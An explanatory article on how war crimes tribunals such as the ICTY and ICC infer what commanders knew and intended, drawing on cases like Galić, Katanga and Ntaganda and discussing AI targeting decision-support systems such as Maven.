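# How war crimes tribunals establish what a commander knew, and whether AI systems could be held to a similar standard

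## The rules, the courts and the AI tools involved

War crimes tribunals try individuals for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that limit how armies may fight. When the charge concerns an attack that killed civilians, the judges have to decide what the person behind the attack knew at the time, because the damage looks the same whether the attack was a crime or a mistake. An officer who shells a house knowing that only families live there has committed a crime, but one who shells it because every available report describes an enemy headquarters may have made a terrible mistake.

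A court cannot inspect a commander's mind, and it usually starts work long after the events. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, and the trial judgment, the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), came more than nine years after he left the post. The evidence that survives by then consists of orders, situation reports, protests delivered to headquarters, witnesses' memories and the places where shells landed. Tribunals have developed a method for inferring what a commander knew from this kind of evidence. Armed forces have now begun to put software between the raw intelligence and the officer who decides. This makes it harder to say what a commander knows, because the software has already analysed much of the intelligence. It also raises the question of whether anyone could hold the software itself to a standard like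 the one tribunals apply to commanders.

### Three rules for an attack, and one for doubt

The rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes those conventions, publishes the text.

The rule of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances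 at the time. A school can therefore become a military objective when troops move in and stop being one when they move out, so an attacker needs information that is both correct and current.

The proportionality rule, in Article 51(5)(b), applies once the target is a military objective. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee. A strike that kills forty people may therefore comply with the rule if nobody could have known about them, and a reckless strike may break it even if it happens to hit an empty street.

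Feasible precautions, in Article 57, are the practicable steps that an attacker must take to get the other two judgments right. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- call off a planned attack if the expected harm would be excessive.

The duty continues after the order goes out. Attackers must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective advance warning where circumstances permit and, where several targets would yield a similar advantage, choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. "Feasible" is a flexible term, but Quéguiner, writing on precautions in attack, argues that the rules are clear standards of conduct, and that the drafters chose such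 terms because some mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable.

If an attacker checks and still cannot tell whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol says that the person counts as one. Article 52 similarly requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not in military use, and it gives a school as one example. Read literally, the rule for persons would forbid firing whenever any doubt remained, which almost no attack in a city could satisfy. The ICTY in *Galić* adopted a more workable reading, under which nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available to the attacker, that the person is a combatant.

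Some states have not joined the Protocol, including the United States, which signed but never ratified it. However, the *Galić* judges held that the ban on attacking civilians is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, and that the ban applies in all armed conflicts.

### When a breach is also a crime

Breaking one of these rules does not by itself make anyone a criminal. The Protocol binds the parties to a conflict, and when a state's forces fail to verify a target properly, the state has breached its obligations and may owe reparation. It may do so even if no single person in the chain behaved badly enough to deserve prison. A criminal court needs more. The *Galić* judgment lists four conditions, which come from an earlier ICTY case against Duško Tadić:

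1. The act must infringe a rule of international humanitarian law (another name for the law of armed conflict).
2. That rule must be customary law, or a treaty rule that applied to the parties.
3. The violation must be serious, which means that the rule protects important values and that the victim suffered grave consequences.
4. The law must make the individual who broke the rule criminally responsible.

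In practice, most of the argument concerns the last condition. The judges found that attacks on civilians easily met it. The Protocol classes wilful attacks on civilians as a "grave breach", a violation for which states agreed to try individuals, and the Yugoslav penal code of 1990 already punished them. A failure to take feasible precautions, however, breaches Article 57 but is not listed as a separate offence among either the Protocol's grave breaches or the International Criminal Court's war crimes. In a criminal trial, it matters mainly as evidence about something else, such as whether the attacker cared who was in the building.

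To convict a person of a war crime, the prosecution must prove the mental element, a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Although a state can breach the law through confusion, a person commits a war crime only if they had the state of mind that the crime requires, which is why so much of these trials concerns what the accused knew.

### The two courts

The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on 25 May 1993, while the fighting continued. According to the *Legacy website of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia*, the tribunal indicted 161 people, accounted for all of them, and closed on 31 December 2017. Its founding document, the UN Security Council's *Statute of the International Tribunal* (1993), limited it to serious violations committed in the territory of the former Yugoslavia since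 1991 and gave it priority over national courts. It could try only natural persons, so it could not have tried a state, an arms company or a computer program. The only punishment its trial judges could impose was imprisonment.

In the original design, three judges sat in each Trial Chamber and five in the Appeals Chamber. They worked without a jury and had to give written reasons. Either side could appeal on the ground that the trial judges had made an error of law that invalidated the decision, or an error of fact that led to a miscarriage of justice. Unlike jury verdicts, the written decisions form a large public record of judges explaining, document by document, why they believed a commander knew something, and of other judges checking their reasoning.

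The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court established by a treaty, the *1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, which entered into force on 1 July 2002. States that join accept its jurisdiction over their territory and citizens. The ICC steps in only where national courts fail to do justice, whereas the ICTY had priority over national courts. Article 8 of the Statute gives the ICC jurisdiction over war crimes, defined as grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and other serious violations of the laws of war. The ICC also has trial and appeals chambers, and a pre-trial chamber first decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

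Both courts require the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt; at the ICC this is in Article 66 of the Rome Statute. The ICTY's appeal judges resisted attempts to turn the phrase into a number or a looser formula. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the tribunal's remaining work, collects their rulings under the heading *Standard of proof*. In the case of Milan Martić, the trial judges described the standard in a footnote as a "high degree of probability", which the Appeals Chamber called confusing and wrong. To convict, judges must be satisfied that guilt is the only reasonable explanation of the evidence. In a case from the sister tribunal for Rwanda, the appeal judges said that a reasonable doubt must rest on logic and common sense and have some link to the evidence, or to gaps in it.

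When the evidence is circumstantial, guilt must be the only reasonable inference from it. If the evidence also supports another reasonable conclusion consistent with innocence, the court must acquit, even if guilt looks more likely. This standard applies to every fact the conviction depends on, as well as to the final verdict.

The case of Mitar Vasiljević, also in the IRMCT's collection, shows how much can depend on one such fact. Vasiljević helped to take seven Muslim men at gunpoint to the bank of the river Drina, where gunmen shot them. The trial judges were not satisfied that he had killed anyone himself, but they found that he had known, from what others had told him, that the men were going to be killed and not exchanged as prisoners. They convicted him of murder because they found that he shared the intent to kill. The Appeals Chamber reversed the finding about what he had known on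 the way to the river. He had still stood behind the men with a gun shortly before the shooting, but without the earlier knowledge, intent to kill was no longer the only reasonable inference, so it also overturned the finding of shared intent.

This standard is in tension with the rule on doubtful civilians, because doubt protects the potential target during an attack but the accused at trial. The judges in *Galić* accepted both. A soldier must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but to convict the soldier, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person in those circumstances could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. Some attacks that the law forbids will therefore end without a conviction, so an acquittal does not establish that the attack was lawful.

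### Knowing about the target and knowing about the troops

"What did the commander know?" can mean two different things, and the ICTY Statute deals with them in separate paragraphs. Article 7(1) covers anyone who planned, instigated, ordered or committed a crime, or aided and abetted it. In a case about an attack, this is the attacker, meaning the person who plans, orders or launches it, whatever their rank. The court asks what the attacker knew about the target, such as who was in the building and what the last surveillance flight had shown.

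Article 7(3) covers the superior, a commander charged with failing to prevent or punish crimes that subordinates committed. The court asks whether the commander knew, or had reason to know, that his troops were about to commit crimes or had already done so, even if he had never heard of the particular building. The ICC's test for military superiors uses "should have known" instead of "had reason to know". The same general can be charged both as an attacker and as a superior over the same siege, and evidence that proves one charge may be useless for the other. A general who receives a complaint from UN observers that snipers are shooting at trams learns a good deal about his troops, but not whether a given apartment block held a mortar team. Targeting software provides facts about targets, so it bears mostly on the attacker's knowledge.

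### AI decision-support systems

In targeting, an AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to find, rank or assess targets for a human who makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides the work of these tools into describing, forecasting and recommending. A system may flag a vehicle in drone footage, predict where a unit will move next, or propose a target and a weapon to use on it, and some systems do all three.

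The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in Sari, 2026). Such weapons need not be new or contain any AI. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, has searched for, tracked and fired at targets without operator input since 1980. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a human accepts the output and acts on it.

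The line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, whose category depends on a setting. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. They also warn that people who over-rely on a decision-support system may end up passively approving whatever it recommends. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, notes that these systems have a human in the loop by definition. This means that a person takes the final decision, but that person may not have looked at anything besides the screen. The legal duty still rests with them. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC insists that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

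The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI tools as fully integrated into current conflicts, mainly in planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its use in the American air campaign that began on 28 February. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It listed targets by category, ranked them by importance, identified the unit best placed to strike and suggested munitions. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Officers were supposed to review every target before the order to strike.

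The scale makes that review hard to picture. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock, though many teams would have shared the work. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Critics at a Washington hearing that month warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The dispute over the US strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the campaign is partly about whether AI had any role.

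In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence in the record of Project Maven for advocates' claim that AI makes targeting more accurate and spares civilians. A rise in deaths after the software arrived does not prove that the software caused it, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. To separate these possible causes, an investigator would need to know what the system showed for each strike and what the officer did with that information.

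## Deciding what must be proved about the person who attacked

Different war crimes require different states of mind, so a prosecutor has to choose the charge before knowing which evidence matters. Suppose an artillery officer shells an apartment block and kills the residents. The officer may have wanted them dead, or may have wanted only to destroy a radio mast on the roof while knowing that they would die. Or the officer may have thought people might be living there and fired anyway, which is recklessness, a concept closely related to what lawyers from continental Europe call *dolus eventualis*. The officer may also never have thought about residents, although any careful officer would have. That is negligence, and in principle neither the ICTY nor the ICC convicts an attacker for it. The two courts differ over recklessness, which matters because officers in war nearly always act on incomplete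 information.

### How the ICTY came to include recklessness

The ICTY Statute did not define the crime of attacking civilians, so the judges had to work out its mental element. They made an early attempt in 2000, in the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. The Case Matrix Network, an online collection of rulings sorted by legal element, reproduces their test, which required the attacker to have acted "intentionally in the knowledge, or when it was impossible not to know", that civilians were the target. The second half of that phrase applies to an attacker who denies knowing something that nobody in the same position could have missed. It doesn't obviously cover an attacker who saw a fair chance that the people in a building were civilians and attacked anyway.

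The trial judges in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003) went further, adopting the ICRC commentary's explanation of the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I's list of grave breaches. Under that explanation, a person acts wilfully by acting consciously and with intent, and this includes someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. A person who acts without thinking about the consequences is negligent and does not commit the crime. The judges also rejected the suggestion in *Blaškić* that military necessity could sometimes justify targeting civilians, because the Protocol's ban contains no exceptions.

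They also required the prosecution to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. If that status was in doubt, the prosecution must also rule out any reasonable belief that the victim was a combatant, as described above.

"Should have been aware" is usually the language of negligence, which the judges had excluded one paragraph earlier. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's own summary of the case, omits those words and says only that the attacker must have been aware. But in the 2016 trial judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb political leader, which the Case Matrix Network also excerpts, the judges repeated the full phrase directly after saying that negligence is not enough.

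The two statements are consistent if they are separate requirements. The attacker must at least have accepted the risk of hitting civilians, and no reasonable person, given the facts, would have taken the victims for combatants. If only the second requirement is met, the attacker was careless. An attacker who meets only the first took a risk, but believed the victims were combatants, as a reasonable person could have.

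The findings in the same collection on individual sniper shootings around Sarajevo show how the judges used this test. Munira Zametica, aged 48, was fetching water when a sniper shot her from about 1,100 metres. The judges reasoned that a well-equipped shooter would have seen a civilian woman, and that a shooter without a telescopic sight or binoculars would have been reckless to disregard the possibility that she was a civilian. They therefore didn't need to know what equipment the shooter had.

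The shooting of Mejra Jusovic was a closer case. A sniper shot her at six o'clock on a July morning while she was carrying wood. There was no clear evidence about the light, and the majority accepted that the shooter might not have noticed that she was a middle-aged civilian. But the ground was open and there was no military presence nearby, which should have prompted the shooter to check before firing. The majority found "reckless disregard of the possibility that she was a civilian". This comes close to convicting someone for failing to check. If this differs from negligence, it is because a person who aims several shots at a figure they cannot identify is at least thinking about that figure.

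In 2005, the judges trying Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik did not go as far as the judges in *Galić*. They defined the crime in terms of intent and left open whether anything less than intent would be enough, because the question did not arise in their case.

Two related charges require proof of different mental states. For a disproportionate attack, the *Galić* judges required that the attacker acted wilfully and knew of facts from which excessive civilian casualties were to be expected. The attacker need not have concluded that the casualties would be excessive; the test was what a reasonably well-informed person would have foreseen. The crime of spreading terror among civilians is harder to prove, because the attacker must have specifically intended the terror, and recklessness is not enough. The majority convicted Galić of terror, and the chamber therefore dismissed the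 separate counts of attacking civilians.

### Intent and knowledge at the ICC

The ICC has a written rule where the ICTY had case law. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for every crime unless the law provides otherwise. It distinguishes between a person's conduct, its consequences and the surrounding circumstances. In the artillery example, the conduct is firing at the building, the consequence is that people die, and one of the circumstances is that those people are civilians. The Article sets a test for each:

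- **Conduct:** the person means to engage in it.
- **Consequence:** the person means to cause it, or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.
- **Circumstance:** the person is aware that it exists.

Most of the argument has been over the phrase "in the ordinary course of events". The ICC (2014) interpreted it in the trial of Germain Katanga, a militia commander from Ituri in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges required "virtual certainty", meaning that the person must find it nearly impossible to imagine that the consequence will not follow, unless something unexpected intervenes. They noted that the Statute uses the words "will occur", which rule out awareness of a mere likelihood or possibility. The standard cannot be absolute certainty either, because nobody can prove that about the future.

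This standard applies only to consequences that the person did not want. Someone who shells a house to kill the family inside intends their deaths, even if the gun is inaccurate and will probably miss.

Article 8 of the Statute defines the attack crimes. Article 8(2)(b)(i) covers intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population or against individual civilians not taking a direct part in hostilities, and Article 8(2)(b)(ii) covers intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers disproportionate attacks. It requires that the attacker launched the attack knowing it would cause incidental harm to civilians, civilian objects or the environment that would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated.

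The Rome Statute adds the words "clearly" and "overall" to the Protocol's proportionality rule. "Clearly" keeps close cases out of the criminal courts, and "overall" lets the defence point to advantages beyond the building that was hit, such as the strike's effect on a wider offensive.

A footnote in the Elements of Crimes, which the member states adopted to help judges apply the Statute, may narrow the crime further. Under the Elements, the prosecution normally does not have to prove that the accused made a value judgement, such as a torturer thinking the victim's pain was "severe". The footnote makes an exception for disproportionate attacks, where the accused must have judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. The court must evaluate that judgement on the information available to the accused at the time.

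Read literally, this requires proof that a commander thought the attack was clearly excessive and went ahead anyway. That would favour a commander who places almost no value on enemy civilians, since such a person would seldom think an attack excessive. The footnote's second sentence allows a less lenient reading, in which judges ask what the commander must have concluded from the information available. On that reading, a commander who knew that a strike would kill two hundred people to destroy one truck could not escape liability by claiming to find this acceptable. The *Galić* approach avoids the problem because it requires that the commander knew the circumstances and leaves the court to decide whether the attack was excessive.

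### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The Article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who sincerely believed that a clinic was a barracks lacked the awareness that Article 30 requires, however foolish the belief. In practice, judges are unlikely to accept that someone sincerely believed something absurd, so reasonableness still matters, but only as evidence that the belief was sincere. Under *Galić*, by contrast, the test itself includes whether a reasonable person could have held the belief.

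Mistakes about the law are less likely to be a defence than mistakes about the facts. A commander who knows that a building houses only journalists, but thinks the law permits attacks on journalists, generally has no defence. The ICC judges in *Katanga* similarly said that, for murder as a war crime, the killer must know the facts that made the victim a civilian but need not have concluded that the victim was one.

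### Katanga and Ntaganda

Both of the ICC's main judgments on attacks against civilians concern the war in Ituri, which the court classified as a non-international conflict. The relevant crime is therefore the one in Article 8(2)(e)(i), which uses the same words as Article 8(2)(b)(i). The Statute makes disproportionate attacks a crime only in international conflicts, so the court could not test the "clearly excessive" threshold in either case.

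*Katanga* concerned an attack on the village of Bogoro on 24 February 2003. The judges held that the crime of attacking civilians is complete once someone launches the attack, even if nobody is hurt. They treated the choice of target as part of the attacker's conduct, so the attacker must have meant to target civilians. The attacker must also have been aware that they were civilians. An attack aimed at a military objective that harms civilians only incidentally falls outside this crime. Whether an indiscriminate attack falls within it depends on the attacker's state of mind.

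This was difficult to apply at Bogoro, because villagers had taken shelter in a militia camp there. At least 60 people died, including at least 25 children. The judges inferred intent from how the victims were killed. Six children were fleeing with two women when the attackers shot the women and killed the children with machetes, which require the killer to stand next to the victim. Stray bullets could have hit the women, but the judges concluded from the machete killings that the attackers had targeted the whole group deliberately.

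Those findings were about the fighters on the ground. A majority convicted Katanga himself as an accessory, with Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert dissenting (ICC, *Germain Katanga found guilty of four counts of war crimes*, 2014). *Katanga* is therefore more useful for understanding the legal test than for showing how to prove that a distant commander chose civilians as the target.

The judges had to do this in the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, a senior commander of the UPC/FPLC, a militia on the other side of the same conflict. In its 2019 judgment, the ICC found that he and other leaders had agreed on a plan to drive all members of the Lendu ethnic group out of the places they attacked. Commanders gave their troops the order *kupiga na kuchaji*, which the troops understood to mean attacking Lendu civilians and looting their property. The judges concluded from the plan and the orders that Ntaganda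 intended civilians to be attacked and killed, so they did not need to ask how likely he had thought the deaths were.

The judges did need virtual certainty for the recruitment of children under 15 into the militia and the rape of those children, where the leaders had not necessarily wanted every result. They found that these crimes were "not simply a risk that they accepted" but something the leaders had foreseen with virtual certainty. The judges would not have needed to draw that contrast if accepting a risk were clearly enough.

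In *Ntaganda*, doubt about whether victims had been fighting also limited the murder findings. The Lendu fighters in the town of Mongbwalu wore no uniforms and included women and children, so the judges could not tell from a body's age, sex or clothing whether the person had been fighting. They therefore found murder unproven for the people killed during the assault itself, but proven for people killed in house-to-house searches after the fighting had ended. They still included the assault in their findings on the charge of attacking civilians, because the troops had fired at everyone and that crime does not require proof that any particular victim was a civilian. PML Daily's *ICC Appeals Chamber confirms 30-year jail term for DRC rebel leader Ntaganda* (2021) reported that Ntaganda's appeal failed.

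### The warrants over Ukraine's power grid

In both Ituri cases, the killing was at close range or the orders were openly directed at an ethnic group. Missile strikes on power stations are harder to judge, because both hospitals and armies use the electricity. In March 2024, ICC judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they added the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, according to the ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024). The warrants cover strikes between 10 October 2022 and at least 9 March 2023.

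*Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC* (Khan, 2024) sets out the prosecution's two arguments for the first pair. The first is that some of the power plants and substations were civilian objects, so attacking them was a crime. The second is that others may have been military objectives when the missiles struck, but the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The judges found "reasonable grounds to believe" both arguments, according to Courthouse News.

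Russia has repeatedly said that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, according to The Star's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024). Even if that were true of a given substation, it would answer only the first branch, and perhaps not fully. If the commanders had false information about what the substation supplied, they made a mistake of fact. If they knew what it supplied but believed that the law allows attacks on anything that helps an enemy's economy, they made a mistake of law, which is a much weaker defence.

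Renault (2026), in *Strategy of darkness*, a lawyer's commentary for the International Bar Association, reads the warrants as a major clarification of the law. He argues that the harm was clearly excessive because of the scale of the blackouts and their timing in winter, and he cites public statements by Russian officials about using the strikes to force negotiations as evidence of intent. These are plausible arguments for a trial. But he also calls the warrants a "ruling", which overstates them, because "reasonable grounds to believe" is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt and the court has not yet heard the defence. Khan did not explain in his statement how the prosecution would show that either commander personally judged the harm to be clearly excessive, as the footnote seems to require. Renault thought in June 2026 that arrests remained unlikely while Vladimir Putin was in power,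 so a court may not interpret the footnote for a long time.

### Does the ICC reach recklessness?

ICC judges have disagreed about whether Article 30 includes *dolus eventualis*. In 2007, the pre-trial chamber in the case of Thomas Lubanga, another Ituri militia leader, held that it does. Two years later, a different pre-trial chamber rejected that reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and the *Katanga* judges followed the *Bemba* decision.

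Those who want the court to accept recklessness as sufficient rely partly on the words "unless otherwise provided" in Article 30. The Statute places its list of war crimes "within the established framework of international law", and the *Katanga* judges relied on that phrase to take their definition of "attack" from the Additional Protocols. Perhaps the meaning of "wilfully" can come from there too. They also argue that requiring awareness gives commanders a reason not to look, since an officer who doesn't send a drone over a building can avoid learning that there are children in it.

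The main argument against a recklessness standard is textual. The words "will occur" do not naturally mean "might occur". An earlier draft of the Statute contained a definition of recklessness in brackets, and the negotiators left it out. Article 28 applies a "should have known" test to military superiors, so the drafters knew how to write a lower standard when they wanted one. Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The *Galić* test protects an attacker whose belief a reasonable person could have shared, which makes a further objection less persuasive. Some fear that a recklessness standard would make criminals of ordinary officers, who always accept some risk of error.

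The text better supports the narrower reading, at least for consequences. The law on circumstances is less settled, because Article 30 requires awareness that a circumstance "exists" but does not specify how sure a person must be, and the *Katanga* judges defined virtual certainty only for consequences. An attacker who is 95% sure that a house holds civilians is presumably aware that it does, but it is much harder to say that of someone who is 30% sure.

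The judges in *Katanga* treated the target as part of the conduct, which also leaves some room to convict reckless attackers. A gunner who shells a neighbourhood without caring who lives there could be said to mean to hit whoever is there, including civilians. The judges allowed that indiscriminate attacks may reveal an intent to target civilians, so courts may convict in the worst cases of recklessness by treating them as intentional.

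### One commander before both courts

In a hypothetical case, a commander thinks a building is 70% likely to be an enemy headquarters and 30% likely to be an ordinary apartment block. The commander orders a strike without checking further. The building is an apartment block, and the strike kills twenty residents.

The 70% describes the commander's belief, not the standard of proof. Judges must be sure beyond reasonable doubt of what the commander believed, even if the commander was uncertain. The result then depends on where the 70% came from and what else the commander knew.

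| What else is true | ICTY, following *Galić* | ICC, following *Katanga* |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports supported the estimate | Acquittal: a reasonable person could have believed the building was military | Acquittal: the commander was not aware that the target was civilian |
| The estimate was a sincere hunch that every available report contradicted | Conviction possible: the commander accepted the risk, and no reasonable person could have shared the belief | Probably acquittal: an honest mistake negates awareness, even if it was unreasonable |
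| The commander knew that families lived upstairs whether or not there was a headquarters below | Conviction for a disproportionate attack if the known circumstances pointed to excessive casualties | Conviction only if the harm was clearly excessive and the commander judged it so, on the literal reading of the footnote |

The courts differ most in the second row, where the commander ignored the evidence but did not lie about what they believed. Such a commander does not seem to be guilty under the ICC's rules.

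The answer may also change if the commander does this repeatedly. If each of ten strikes has an independent 30% chance of hitting an apartment block, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. At least one mistake is then nearly a virtual certainty, even though a mistake in any particular strike is not. The same arithmetic would apply to software with a known error rate. In *Ntaganda*, the judges asked what the leaders foresaw from carrying out their plan as a whole, and a prosecutor might try the same approach with a bombing campaign. It would help only with consequences such as deaths. The crime of directing an attack against civilians would still require proof that the commander meant civilians to be the target, and this commander was hoping to hit a headquarters every time.

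## Deciding what must be proved about a superior who did not attack

Command responsibility is a superior's liability for the crimes of subordinates. It covers only troops under the superior's effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes, regardless of the formal chain of command. The superior must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The prosecution must also prove something about what the superior knew, and courts have disagreed since 1945 about the minimum required.

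### Yamashita and the Nuremberg trials

Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. The International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer* records allegations that his troops killed, tortured and raped thousands of civilians. After he surrendered in September 1945, the United States tried him before a military commission in Manila for failing to control his troops. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. The commission convicted him and sentenced him to death.

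Yamashita's lawyers took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which refused in February 1946 to reweigh the evidence and left it to the officers on the commission to decide whether he had taken adequate measures to control his troops. Justices Frank Murphy and Wiley Rutledge dissented. Murphy found no precedent for a charge that did not allege the commander knew of the crimes. Rutledge could not tell whether the commission had convicted Yamashita of ignoring crimes he knew about or of negligently failing to discover them. The case is therefore a poor guide for later courts deciding how much a commander must have known to be guilty.

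American judges at Nuremberg then gave two different answers. The UN War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reports the case against Wilhelm List and other senior German officers over reprisal killings and destruction in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway. Amnesty International's *Amicus Curiae Observations on Superior Responsibility* (2009), a brief to the ICC, quotes the judges' holding that a commander who fails to "require and obtain complete information" cannot use his own failure as a defence. Eight months later, the judges in the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948) required much more serious neglect, amounting to "a wanton, immoral disregard" of what the commander's subordinates were doing. O'Sullivan's *New court, same division* cites those words from a standard textbook.

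### What counts as having reason to know

The ICTY's judges needed several appeals to work out what "had reason to know" means. They started from Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, which makes superiors responsible if they had information that "should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach (ICTY, 2008). The IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* (2008) collects the main rulings.

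The leading judgment, from February 2001, concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees. The Appeals Chamber held that a superior has reason to know if "some general information in his possession" puts him on notice of possible crimes by his subordinates. The information may be written or oral, and it need not describe any particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who hears that some of his soldiers have a violent or unstable character, or have been drinking before a mission.

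The superior need not have read the information, as long as it was provided or available to him. But the judges also held that neglecting to acquire information is not an offence under Article 7(3), which punishes a failure to act despite knowledge. Suppose two generals know nothing about beatings in the camps they control. One has an unopened report about the beatings on his desk, and the other never set up a system for such reports to reach him. The second general may well have been the worse commander, but only the first had reason to know.

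The judges who tried Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, treated criminal negligence as an additional basis for convicting a superior, alongside knowing and having reason to know. In 2002, the Appeals Chamber called this an error of law and advised trial chambers not to describe superior responsibility in terms of negligence. It also distinguished between information about the general situation and information about the superior's own subordinates. Knowing that massacres are taking place in his country does not by itself put a mayor on notice that his own police may join in.

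Although the test avoids the word "negligence", it still covers some negligence in the ordinary sense. A superior meets it if he reads an alarming report and fails to see what it means. The test excludes only carelessness in gathering the information.

The information must also relate to the crime charged. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in eastern Bosnia, where he saw a guard beat a detainee named Ekrem Zeković, ostensibly as punishment for trying to escape. A beating can amount to torture only if it is inflicted for a prohibited purpose, such as punishing the victim or extracting information. The Appeals Chamber therefore held in 2003 that a superior who had notice of beatings can be convicted over torture only if he also had some information, however general, that alerted him to the risk of beatings for a prohibited purpose.

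Krnojelac had such information. He knew that the prisoners were there because they were Muslims and that they were mistreated, and his guards often interrogated them. The ICTY later explained that the beating he witnessed could not prove that he knew of other torture, but that, given this background, it was alarming enough to give him reason to know. By the same logic, a general who learns that his troops loot houses is not yet on notice that they shell civilians.

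Courts still had to decide what earlier unpunished crimes showed about a superior's knowledge. Amir Kubura led a Bosnian army brigade in the corps that Enver Hadžihasanović commanded, and a court convicted both men as superiors, according to IWPR's *Bosnian Commanders' Jail Terms Cut*. Kubura knew that his soldiers had plundered the Ovnak area in June 1993 but did not punish them. In November they plundered the town of Vareš. The trial judges reasoned that he could not have ignored the likelihood that they would plunder again.

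The Appeals Chamber rejected that step in 2008 because it made notice automatic. Unpunished crimes may be alarming enough to call for inquiry, partly because soldiers are likely to take impunity as acceptance or even encouragement, but judges have to look at the circumstances each time. Kubura still lost on this point because the appeal judges considered the orders he had received on 4 November alarming enough to require him to inquire.

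### General Strugar and the Old Town of Dubrovnik

None of these rulings specified how large a risk the information has to reveal. That question decided part of the case against Pavle Strugar, a lieutenant-general in the Yugoslav People's Army. His forces blockaded the Croatian port of Dubrovnik from 1 October 1991. They advanced on the city in late October and again in mid-November, both times shelling its Old Town, a World Heritage site with 7,000 to 8,000 residents. By then they held all the surrounding ground except Mount Srđ, which stands directly above the Old Town and has a Napoleonic fortress on it. Strugar ordered an attack on the mountain for 6 December.

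The ICTY's *Judgement in the Case the Prosecutor v. Pavle Strugar* (2005), a summary read out in court by the presiding judge, describes the attack. The artillery opened fire shortly before six in the morning, and fewer than 40 soldiers advanced on the fortress. Captain Vladimir Kovačević directed them from a plateau with a clear view of the Old Town, about two kilometres away. Some shells landed in the Old Town almost from the start. At about eight o'clock the soldiers were so close to the fortress that the artillery had to stop firing at it, and the gunners turned their full force on the city.

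The shelling lasted more than ten hours. In the Old Town it killed two people, seriously wounded two more and damaged 52 buildings, destroying six of them. The judges found no military targets there.

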